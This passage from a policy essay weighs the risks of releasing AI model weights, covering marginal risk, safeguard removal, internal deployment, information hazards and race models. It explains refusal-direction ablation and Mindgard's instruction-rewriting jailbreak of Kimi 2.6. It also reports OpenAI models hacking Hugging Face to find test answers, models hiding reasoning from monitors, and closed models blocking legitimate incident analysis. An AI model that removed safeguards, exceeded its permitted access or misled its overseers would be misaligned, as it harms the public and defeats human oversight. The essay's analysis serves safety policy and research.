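A fixed baseline would solve this problem. If the policy compared every model with R₀, it would allow the first two releases and stop the third. The third developer could fairly complain that its model adds no more than the first one did, and that withholding it would not undo the earlier releases. Another difficulty, which Zhang notes, is that researchers often cannot agree on what the baseline is. For example, a closed model may be able to answer dangerous questions but have safeguards that usually prevent it. An equally capable open model looks harmless if the baseline is what the closed model can do without its safeguards, but much less so if the baseline is what it does with them.

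The two baselines suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to release one model should use the moving baseline, because it needs to know what difference its own decision makes. A government that wants to limit the total danger needs to add up the risks of all releases. It could set a yearly limit on risk for all developers combined, or ban publishing the weights of models above a certain level of ability, but either rule would need a reliable measure of risk, which does not exist yet.

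### When another developer releases anyway

Frank also argues that American restrictions would achieve little because foreign open models would remain available. More generally, if one developer withholds a model and another publishes an equally capable one three months later, the first developer has only delayed the extra risk by three months.

A three-month lag can still be useful. AISI describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders about four months before GLM-5.3 arrived, and the 10,000 flaws they found suggest that they used the time. The same delay would be less useful in biology, because four months is not long enough to stockpile a vaccine.

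The objection also assumes that someone else is about to release an equal model, which was not obviously true of GLM-5.3. It scored 4% on the Anthropic test, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored zero, so attackers who wanted that ability in an open-weight model had no clear alternative. If Z.ai had waited, attackers would probably have had to wait too. A developer has the most influence over what attackers can download when its open-weight model is the most capable available, and almost none when it is several months behind.

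Others object that withholding weights does not prevent misuse. Frank says that closed models can give much of the same help as open ones. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News. Withholding Claude's weights did not stop these users from trying, but Anthropic could see what they were doing, banned their accounts and reported them. Nobody knows how many others it missed. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could not have detected them.

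Closed weights can also leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did. A thief who copies a company's weights can remove the safeguards as easily as someone who downloads them legally. But theft does not usually make the model available to everyone unless the thief publishes it, and a company can make theft harder. The risk of theft is a good reason to protect closed weights better. It would be a reason to publish them only if theft were so likely that keeping them secret would not limit misuse.

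Amodei thinks that barring American companies from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He favours mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

### Safeguards that survive modification

All these difficulties would shrink if a developer could publish a model that attackers could not make dangerous. Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely prevent attackers from doing so, because enough further training can undo any safeguard. Developers can only try to make that training so long and expensive that few attackers will attempt it.

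Teaching a model to refuse is a weak method because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. A more promising method is for the developer to find and remove dangerous material, such as detailed papers on how viruses cause disease, from the training data before training starts. An attacker who later wants the model to know these things would need the missing data to teach it from scratch.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data for models of about 7 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text removed, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training but also discarded many harmless documents.

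The results for larger models are less encouraging. OpenAI tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss, and it was ineffective. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because developers rarely disclose how much data they filtered or how. The few documents a filter misses may matter more in a large model, which can learn more from each one. In research so far, removing a whole scientific field has worked better than removing a narrow topic or a general tendency, such as rudeness, but it also makes the model less useful to honest scientists in that field.

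Filtering is also limited because a model can still read about things it never learned in training. If an attacker gives it the right scientific papers, it may be able to explain and combine them. The attacker still has to find those papers and know which ones matter, so filtering gives some protection, but less as models get better at searching for information themselves.

Modular training is meant to avoid the loss to honest users. The developer trains the model on all the data but directs what it learns from dangerous material into a separate part of the network. The developer can then delete that part from the published version and keep the complete model for approved scientists. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested such a method on small models. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with an earlier method of making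 a trained model forget. Amodei mentioned more recent research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as one reason not to assume that open-weight models must be dangerous. No developer has yet shown that the method works on a frontier model.

Both methods suit biology better than cybersecurity. Most language model users never need to know how to grow a virus, so a developer can remove that knowledge without losing many customers. But programming is one of the main uses of these models, and someone who repairs software needs to understand the same flaws as someone who attacks it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems. Z.ai had even less reason to filter because, according to Axios, it had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities.

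## Whether outside scrutiny makes AI safer

Supporters of open weights also make a safety argument. When anyone can examine a model, more people look for its flaws, so they find more of them and can fix them. Defenders also need tools as good as the attackers', and publishing weights makes those tools available to every defender. If all of this is true, openness could make AI safer even though criminals can download the models too.

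Microsoft and the other companies that signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights rely on a comparison with open-source software, which they say "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They add that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

### Finding flaws

Suppose each team that examines a model has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If n teams work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

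$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

If each outside team has an independent 5% chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one team finds it is about 23% with five teams and 92% with fifty. In practice, teams often run similar tests and miss the same flaws, so each extra team adds less than this calculation suggests. Attackers also look for flaws, and they don't report what they find.

A closed developer can let outside teams test its model through an API, though it may control what they publish. But some research requires access to the model's weights. Tse and colleagues give two examples: interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, and some alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend.

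Take research on why models refuse requests. A researcher gives a model some harmful requests and some harmless ones, and records its internal values as it reads each of them. The difference between the averages of the two sets is a direction, a list of numbers that tends to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The researcher then removes this direction from the model's internal values:

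$$h'=h-(h\cdot r)\,r$$

Here h is the list of internal values at one point in the calculation, r is the direction scaled to length one, and h·r measures how much of that direction is present in h. If the model stops refusing but can still do everything else, then its refusals depended on one small part of what it computes. This experiment requires access to the internal values, so researchers can't run it through an API that returns only text.

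An experiment that shows that a safeguard is fragile also shows people how to remove it. People who want a model without safeguards use much the same edit, called abliteration. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

Other experiments involve retraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises testers to judge an open-weight model by what it can do after someone has deliberately trained it to be harmful. Retraining experiments can also reveal unintended damage. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, so a hospital that adapted a model to its own records might make it less safe without noticing.

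Three results from 2025 and 2026 show what such work can find:

- O'Brien and colleagues tried to retrain the models from which they had filtered dangerous biology. The models' resistance suggests that filtering can produce a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse.
- Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3 removed most of its refusals but left most of its ordinary abilities, so the two were largely separate.
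- Mindgard changed the standing instructions of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and convinced it that it was running in a secure test environment. The model then explained how to make bombs and chemical weapons. It also created a second assistant with even fewer restrictions, and it kept producing such material without further prompting, which worried Garraghan more than the original flaw.

Mindgard changed only the model's instructions, so a tester might have found the same flaw through an API. The other two experiments required control of the weights. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and few companies would let a rival alter their model and publish the results. Open weights let rivals do this, which is an advantage because rivals have a strong motive to look for flaws, and people who doubt the results can repeat the tests.

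Releasing weights helps outside scrutiny less for the most capable models. Researchers who can't afford the chips to run Kimi K3 can't study its internal workings, so the largest open-weight models have fewer independent examiners than small ones. A flaw found in an open-weight model also may not exist in a closed model that is several months ahead of it.

### Fixing a model and fixing a program

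A programmer who finds a security flaw in open-source software can usually trace it to particular lines of code. She corrects them, other programmers check the correction, and users install the new version. Some users are slow to update, but those who do are rid of the flaw.

A model usually has no faulty line of code to correct, because each weight takes part in many different calculations. If a model gives bad medical advice, nobody can normally point to the numbers responsible. Its developer instead trains it further on examples of good advice and hopes that the improvement carries over to untested questions. This training can change other behaviour too. Some faults may be easier to isolate. Abliteration can remove most of a model's refusals with one edit, and researchers may learn to correct other behaviour just as precisely.

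Even a good correction may not reach the people who use the model. A closed developer can replace the faulty version for every customer at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Tse and colleagues point out that a correction to an open-weight model works only if the people who build on the model adopt it. Many will have fine-tuned the old version and would have to repeat that work. If a few popular models underlie most applications, one uncorrected flaw can cause many products to fail in the same way.

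The comparison with software is least convincing for flaws that make misuse easier. A company running a flawed web server wants the fix because it is the likely victim of an attack, but someone using a flawed model to plan an attack benefits from the flaw and will keep the old version. Publicising such a flaw can make matters worse, because more people learn about it and nobody can remove it from the copies already downloaded.

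But users of an open-weight model don't have to wait for its developer to fix a flaw. Mindgard told Moonshot about the flaw in Kimi 2.6 and had not received a reply when CBS News reported the story. A company that runs Kimi on its own computers could retrain the model or add a filter. Customers of a closed model can filter its answers, but they can retrain it only if the developer lets them. The comparison with open-source software is therefore fairly accurate for flaws that users want to remove, such as bias or unreliable answers.

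### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attack began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system to run code on one of its machines. The attacker then collected login credentials and spread through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. Hugging Face had to examine a log of more than 17,000 events.

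Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, but it had to send them large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. By its own account, it finished in hours work that usually takes days, and no stolen credentials left its systems.

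Advocates of open models drew broad lessons from this. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to provide them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Forlini noted that his business depends on open models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks Chinese models handle easily. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, calling the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

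This case shows that a closed model's safeguards can obstruct legitimate defence, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to do the work instead. A single case can't show how often either happens, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 also only worked out what the attacker had done. Hugging Face still had to fix the weaknesses, rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials.

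The same command can be part of an attack or an investigation, and CTech observes that the difference often lies in who issues it and with what authority. A closed developer could therefore prevent refusals like these without publishing its weights, by checking who its customers are and relaxing the safeguards for approved defenders. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access after the attack. Earlier approval would have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the attacker's data and its own credentials to another company. Running an open-weight model avoided that, though a small business without spare chips or security staff would have found that harder.

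OpenAI (2026) established that the attackers were its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. They broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability, looking for the answers to the test. Open weights were therefore necessary for the investigation but not for the attack. But an accident during a company's own test is weak evidence of what criminals would do with the same abilities.

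### Whether equal access favours defenders

The companies behind the July letter, including Hugging Face, argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' so that they can "detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats". In Anthropic's published reply, Dario Amodei disputes that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers" and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he fears that attackers could move much faster than defenders. He compares the defenders' task to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines.

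The letter doesn't actually say that access necessarily favours defenders. It says that open models "broaden defensive capability", which could be true even if they helped attackers more. What matters is how long each side needs to make use of a new model. If both get it on the same day, attackers need a weeks to exploit it and defenders need d weeks to protect people, then

$$\text{weeks of exposure}=\max(0,\;d-a)$$

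In computing, a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and write the fix. If attackers needed two weeks and defenders six, people would be exposed for four weeks. In biology, a model might help design a vaccine, but someone still has to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to millions of people. If attackers needed 26 weeks and defenders 104, people would be exposed for a year and a half. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a better model may not help biological defenders enough, since it speeds up only their analysis and design.

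The formula also shows that equal access is not enough where defence is slower than attack. Defenders then need the model first, but publishing the weights gives it to everyone at the same time. A restricted release can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview did, but only the defenders the company selects. Those without special permission can have difficulty with closed models, as Hugging Face did.

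Amodei wants rigorous tests before release to settle such questions, but tests can only partly settle them. They can measure how much a model helps someone design a virus or find a flaw in a program, but not how quickly a health service could distribute a vaccine or how many companies would install a fix.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

A company that thinks a model is too dangerous to publish could also bar everyone outside the company from using it. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have been debating this, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which the sources said had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Researchers also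 reported that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading account of it.

Some people in the debate wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others questioned whether the companies should train new ones at all. Outsiders can't check what anonymous employees say about models that nobody else has used. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models.

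Companies use their internal models for real work. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic relied heavily on Model 2, an unreleased model, for coding, AI agent tasks and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release them, so the company may not have judged it too dangerous to sell.

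Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, explain why such use carries its own risks. An internal model may have access to the company's code, its training systems and the weights of other models, which a customer's model does not. Employees may also use versions without the usual safeguards. Keeping a model internal therefore affects some risks much more than others:

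| Risk | Effect of keeping the model internal |
|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | Removes it, unless the weights leak |
| Misuse by employees | Leaves it |
| Theft of the weights | Leaves it; the weights are worth more to a thief if no public model is as good |
| Loss of control | Leaves it; the model may have access to sensitive systems |
| Unexamined use | Increases it; customers, rivals and independent researchers can't test the model |

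The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example of a loss of control that withholding a model did not prevent. The most capable model involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The test conditions were partly responsible, since OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left other safeguards off to measure their full ability. But a company needs to run tests like this to find out how dangerous a model is, whether or not it plans to release it.

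Using a model internally before releasing it can also help a company discover problems. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI's staff used for long, open-ended tasks. Monitoring revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused the model and later restored limited access. If OpenAI had sold the model as soon as it passed those tests, customers would have encountered the behaviour first. The episode also shows that a company may start using a model before it understands how the model behaves.

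Some faults in an internal model could still reach the public. Delaney and colleagues warn that a misbehaving model could corrupt the data used to train its successors. Nobody has reported that Model 2 did this, but a company that trains its products on data from an internal model depends on that model being sound. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often improve a released system after the public notices a problem, and that internal systems face no such outside pressure.

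Keeping a model internal is most useful when the main danger is that the public might use it to do harm, such as making a virus. It does much less about a model that deceives its testers, because that model is already running on the company's computers. Some of Mills's sources want companies to stop training new models entirely, which would address this danger more directly than any decision about release.

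## When publishing an idea is itself a risk

A company that keeps a model to itself can still publish what it learned by building it. It can describe its training method, report how well the model did on a task, explain how it made the model safer, or announce that something is possible. Nobody can run a paper the way they can run a set of weights, so the danger is less direct. But one good idea can improve every model built afterwards, and its author can't take it back.

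### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom described many types, including data hazards, in which specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a virus. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a capable person can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when publicity leads people to dangerous information they could already have found.

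OpenAI may have created an idea hazard in September 2024, when it announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI kept the details of the training secret, but said that it had used reinforcement learning (training by reward) and that the model did better with more time to think. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. DeepSeek may have been working on this already, so the timing doesn't prove that the announcement helped. Still, a team that knows a method exists can spend money looking for it with much less fear that the money will be wasted.

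Warnings can have the same effect. In early December 2026, three US government bodies issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #197* that eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses codes meant to withstand quantum computers. A warning like this gives people who run computer systems a reason to replace their old codes, but it also gives attackers a reason to look harder at those codes. It is worth issuing if defenders need a long time to act and attackers would soon find out anyway.

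### Two precedents: fission and bird flu

In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to keep their measurements from Nazi Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris declined, and that spring published evidence that each split released several neutrons. Within days, German scientists wrote to their government about a possible new explosive.

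Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement suggesting that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists later made their own measurement and got a worse result, probably because their graphite was impure. They relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. It is uncertain how much this slowed them, because their project also had too little money. American journals began to hold back papers on fission under a voluntary scheme, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on the subject, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

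Virologists faced a similar decision in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the methods. Supporters of full publication replied that health agencies needed to know which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, and that nobody had a workable system for sending the details only to people who needed them. In March 2012 the board read revised versions and voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

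Szilard's task of keeping fission research secret was easier in some ways than withholding the details of the bird flu experiments. Few laboratories could do the fission work, their staff feared the same enemy, and publication would not have helped anyone defend a city against a nuclear bomb. The bird flu experiments were already finished, Fouchier had described his at a conference, and some of the people who wanted the details were working on defences against the virus. Frontier AI resembles fission in that only a few organisations can do the most advanced work. But those organisations compete for customers, and researchers who move between them take what they know with them.

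### Whether a publication helps attackers or defenders

The debate over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 took much of its language from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker first, and tell the public once the maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI was referring to this practice when it called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics used the same comparison to argue for more openness. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

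Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison holds. They start with what a publication adds for attackers:

- Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another?
- Would they read the publication and understand it?
- Does it contain everything they need, or would they still need money, equipment and other knowledge?
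- Could they turn defensive knowledge around, for example by using the design of a detector to evade it?

A publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what the researcher publishes. An original insight mostly helps experts who nearly had it themselves. Code mostly helps less skilled people, because an expert could rewrite it from the paper. Model weights help people who can't pay for training.

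Defenders may also have had the knowledge already, or may not be able to use it. For them, Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would start working on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how much it costs to get everyone to adopt it. Their examples show how much the last two answers vary:

| Published knowledge | Possible defence | What it takes to spread the defence |
|---|---|---|
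| A flaw in a program | A patch, often within weeks | An automatic update |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the master-key system | Someone has to change the locks in each building |
| How to make a new virus | A vaccine, though some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted attempts to make one | Vaccinating a population |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost none | Nothing that knowledge of enrichment would help with |
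| How to imitate a person's voice | Stop trusting voices, or detect fakes | People change their habits, or phone companies monitor calls |

The bottom row accounts for most of Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts. AI systems can stand in for people, so criminals can use them to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which is useful, hard to give up and impossible to fix with a software patch.

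Software that detects artificial speech or text would help, but attackers can train their systems to avoid it. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. To use such software, a phone company would also have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. When the defenders are large technology companies, their many AI researchers may already have had the idea, so publishing it helps them less than it helps attackers.

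Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out every benefit unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a paper could harm security and still be worth publishing.

One of their rules goes further than the rest. They think researchers should ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same idea, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This avoids the difficulty with marginal risk, where each of ten developers can truthfully say that its own release added little. But if the rest of the field doesn't follow the rule, a researcher who does may give up the credit for a discovery and prevent nothing.

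The framework has no numbers, so two people can apply it to the same paper and disagree. GPT-2 is a warning here, because OpenAI saw no significant misuse before it published the full weights. Since 2020, many of the worst fears have also shifted to hacking, where defenders can write patches, so the contrast with computer security is less sharp than it was. However, a paper about a single flaw is very different from a paper on how to train models to find flaws. The software's maker can fix a single flaw, but attackers and defenders can both use the training method to find new ones for years.

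### How openness affects a race

Publishing an idea can do harm even if nobody misuses it. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers how publication affects competition between developers. It mainly concerns systems as capable as people or far more capable, which their makers might not be able to control. It treats openness about science, source code, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals as separate choices with different effects.

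He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good. A safety method can protect people only if the developer of the dangerous system knows about it, and outsiders who know a developer's goals can object to them. He was more worried about sharing science and source code, and possibly information about capabilities. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their data and computing power, so more of them will be close to the leader.

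Bostrom saw two dangers in a close race. First, a developer might need six months to build and test controls after the rest of its system is finished, and could lose its lead to someone less careful. Second, safety measures might make a system less useful. If the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a long lead could use it without falling behind. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

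He also argued that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. In the near term, he expected openness to be mostly good for society, because more people could use better technology sooner. He was less convinced that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. Developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw, and nothing guarantees that the systems would restrain each other for people's benefit.

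In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016) discussed an early version of Bostrom's paper and reported disagreement about openness both within her field and outside it. One argument against secrecy is that a developer with a long lead might use the time to extend that lead rather than to be careful. Secrecy would then have concentrated power without making anyone safer.

### A model of two teams

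*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the argument about races mathematically. In a version with two teams, each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the higher score builds the first advanced AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

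A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which of them wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by d, and the leader chooses safety level s. The rival can win by choosing a level just below s − d, in which case it can expect a value of almost s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore let the leader win as long as

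$$s-d\leq s(1-e),\quad\text{which means}\quad s\leq\frac{d}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so

$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{d}{e}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{chance of disaster}=1-s$$

When e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 allows a level of only 0.2, which raises that chance to 80%. If the leader with the smaller lead chose a level of 0.6 instead, its rival could win with a level just under 0.5. The rival would value winning this way at about 0.5 and letting the leader win at 0.3, so it would take the greater risk.

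Publishing a training method shrinks d if it helps the rival more than the leader. A commercial embargo keeps d larger, whatever its purpose. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information about who is ahead can be dangerous even if it doesn't change anyone's capability. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and M, where M is no greater than e. Solving the two-team game gives

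$$s_{\text{nobody knows}}=\frac{M}{2e}\qquad\qquad s_{\text{both know}}=\frac{M}{3e}\ \text{on average}$$

If M and e are both 0.5, teams that don't know their own capability or their rival's choose a safety level of 0.5. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is a sixth and the average safety level is a third. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because teams that know the race is close take much greater risks.

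### What the model leaves out

Nobody can measure d or e for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model is more useful for seeing which changes would make a race safer, and a longer lead is only one of them. If the teams trusted each other enough to lower e from 0.5 to 0.1, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. Openness about goals could help build that trust, provided each team finds the other's goals acceptable.

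Some of the assumptions make the race look more dangerous than a real one might be. Under them, only the first team to finish matters, every gain in safety reduces speed by the same amount, and the teams can't make agreements. In an ordinary market, several companies can succeed, and customers may prefer a safe product. Other assumptions make the race look safer. Both teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas real developers might underestimate it. The formula also describes the most careful stable outcome, but if the teams choose at the same time, safety levels as low as d can be stable too.

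A leader may also believe its rival is closer than it is. If the true lead is 0.4 but the leader thinks it is 0.1, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.2 when it could choose 0.8. Accurate information would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%. The American scientists who built the atomic bomb feared a German bomb for years, though Germany had scaled back its project in 1942.

Later work supports this objection. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) modelled races in which the team with the better score doesn't always win. It found that when capabilities are revealed, competitors who learn they are far apart may relax, but those who learn they are close may compete harder. Whether disclosure lowers the risk therefore depends partly on what it reveals, and a developer can't be sure of that in advance if it doesn't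 know its rivals' positions.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed capability results in the hope of slowing the AI race. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), reports how well its models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training, and before fine-tuning. Companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki admitted that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

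OpenAI measured log-perplexity, the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token. If the model gives each correct token a probability p, then over n tokens

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

A lower L means better predictions. OpenAI ran the test on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of the training data. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, each score corresponds to a typical probability for the correct token:

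| Model after pretraining | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% | Roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities that OpenAI can't predict |

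Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his warning that AI-driven research could set off an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He thinks AI will help safety research too, but probably not enough to keep up if pretraining accelerates as much as it can. He had written in September that no lab could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

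The figures don't show how to train a model, but they are still useful to competitors. OpenAI said its progress in pretraining had accelerated steeply in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a huge leap to GPT-6.2, and a further gap to an unreleased model.

A competitor that had doubted whether better pretraining was still worth the money now has a reason to spend more on it. This is an idea hazard, though nobody has shown that the essay changed any company's plans.

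In the race model, disclosure helps if it shows the leader that it is far enough ahead to be careful. OpenAI's essay couldn't do this by itself, because it revealed OpenAI's position to other companies without giving OpenAI any information about theirs. Microsoft soon published its own score on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's permission. Nathan Calvin and others called on Anthropic to do the same. thezvi pointed out that Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and that securities law might make publishing such a figure risky before 14 December.

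An enforceable limit would reduce the risk more than disclosure would. Suppose the lead is 0.1 and the enmity e is 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 80%, and both teams then accept a minimum safety level of 0.7. The leader can now choose 0.8, because its rival would have to go below 0.7 to win. The chance of disaster falls to 20%, although neither the lead nor the enmity has changed. If the rival can break the agreement unnoticed, the chance of disaster returns to 80%.

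So far the proposal contains nothing enforceable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Citing Reuters, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. He did suggest one possible milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning.

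Perplexity would also be an awkward basis for a limit. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies use different test data, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and the score leaves out progress made after pretraining, including reasoning. Because of that last omission, if companies had agreed in 2023 to stop near GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built most of what it released up to GPT-5.2.

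Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model scores 0.8 with tokens that average four bytes, and another scores 0.7 with tokens that average three. The second looks better, but dividing by the number of bytes and converting to bits gives

$$\frac{0.8}{4\ln 2}\approx0.29\qquad\qquad\frac{0.7}{3\ln 2}\approx0.34$$

The first model actually predicts the text better. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting bits per byte for this reason. Companies would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

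OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the proposal. A limit that stopped everyone might preserve OpenAI's position. But the leader would reach the limit first and have to wait while others caught up, so OpenAI could also lose from it. Publishing the figures was a reasonable step if other companies answer with their own and agree on a limit. If they don't, the main effect may be that competitors learn pretraining is worth more investment.

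### Publishing safety research and withholding the rest

Bostrom's distinction suggests publishing safety methods and withholding whatever makes models more capable, but this is difficult because many findings advance both safety and capabilities. Companies say they favour sharing safety work. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called on frontier developers to share safety research, what they learn about new risks, and ways to reduce racing.

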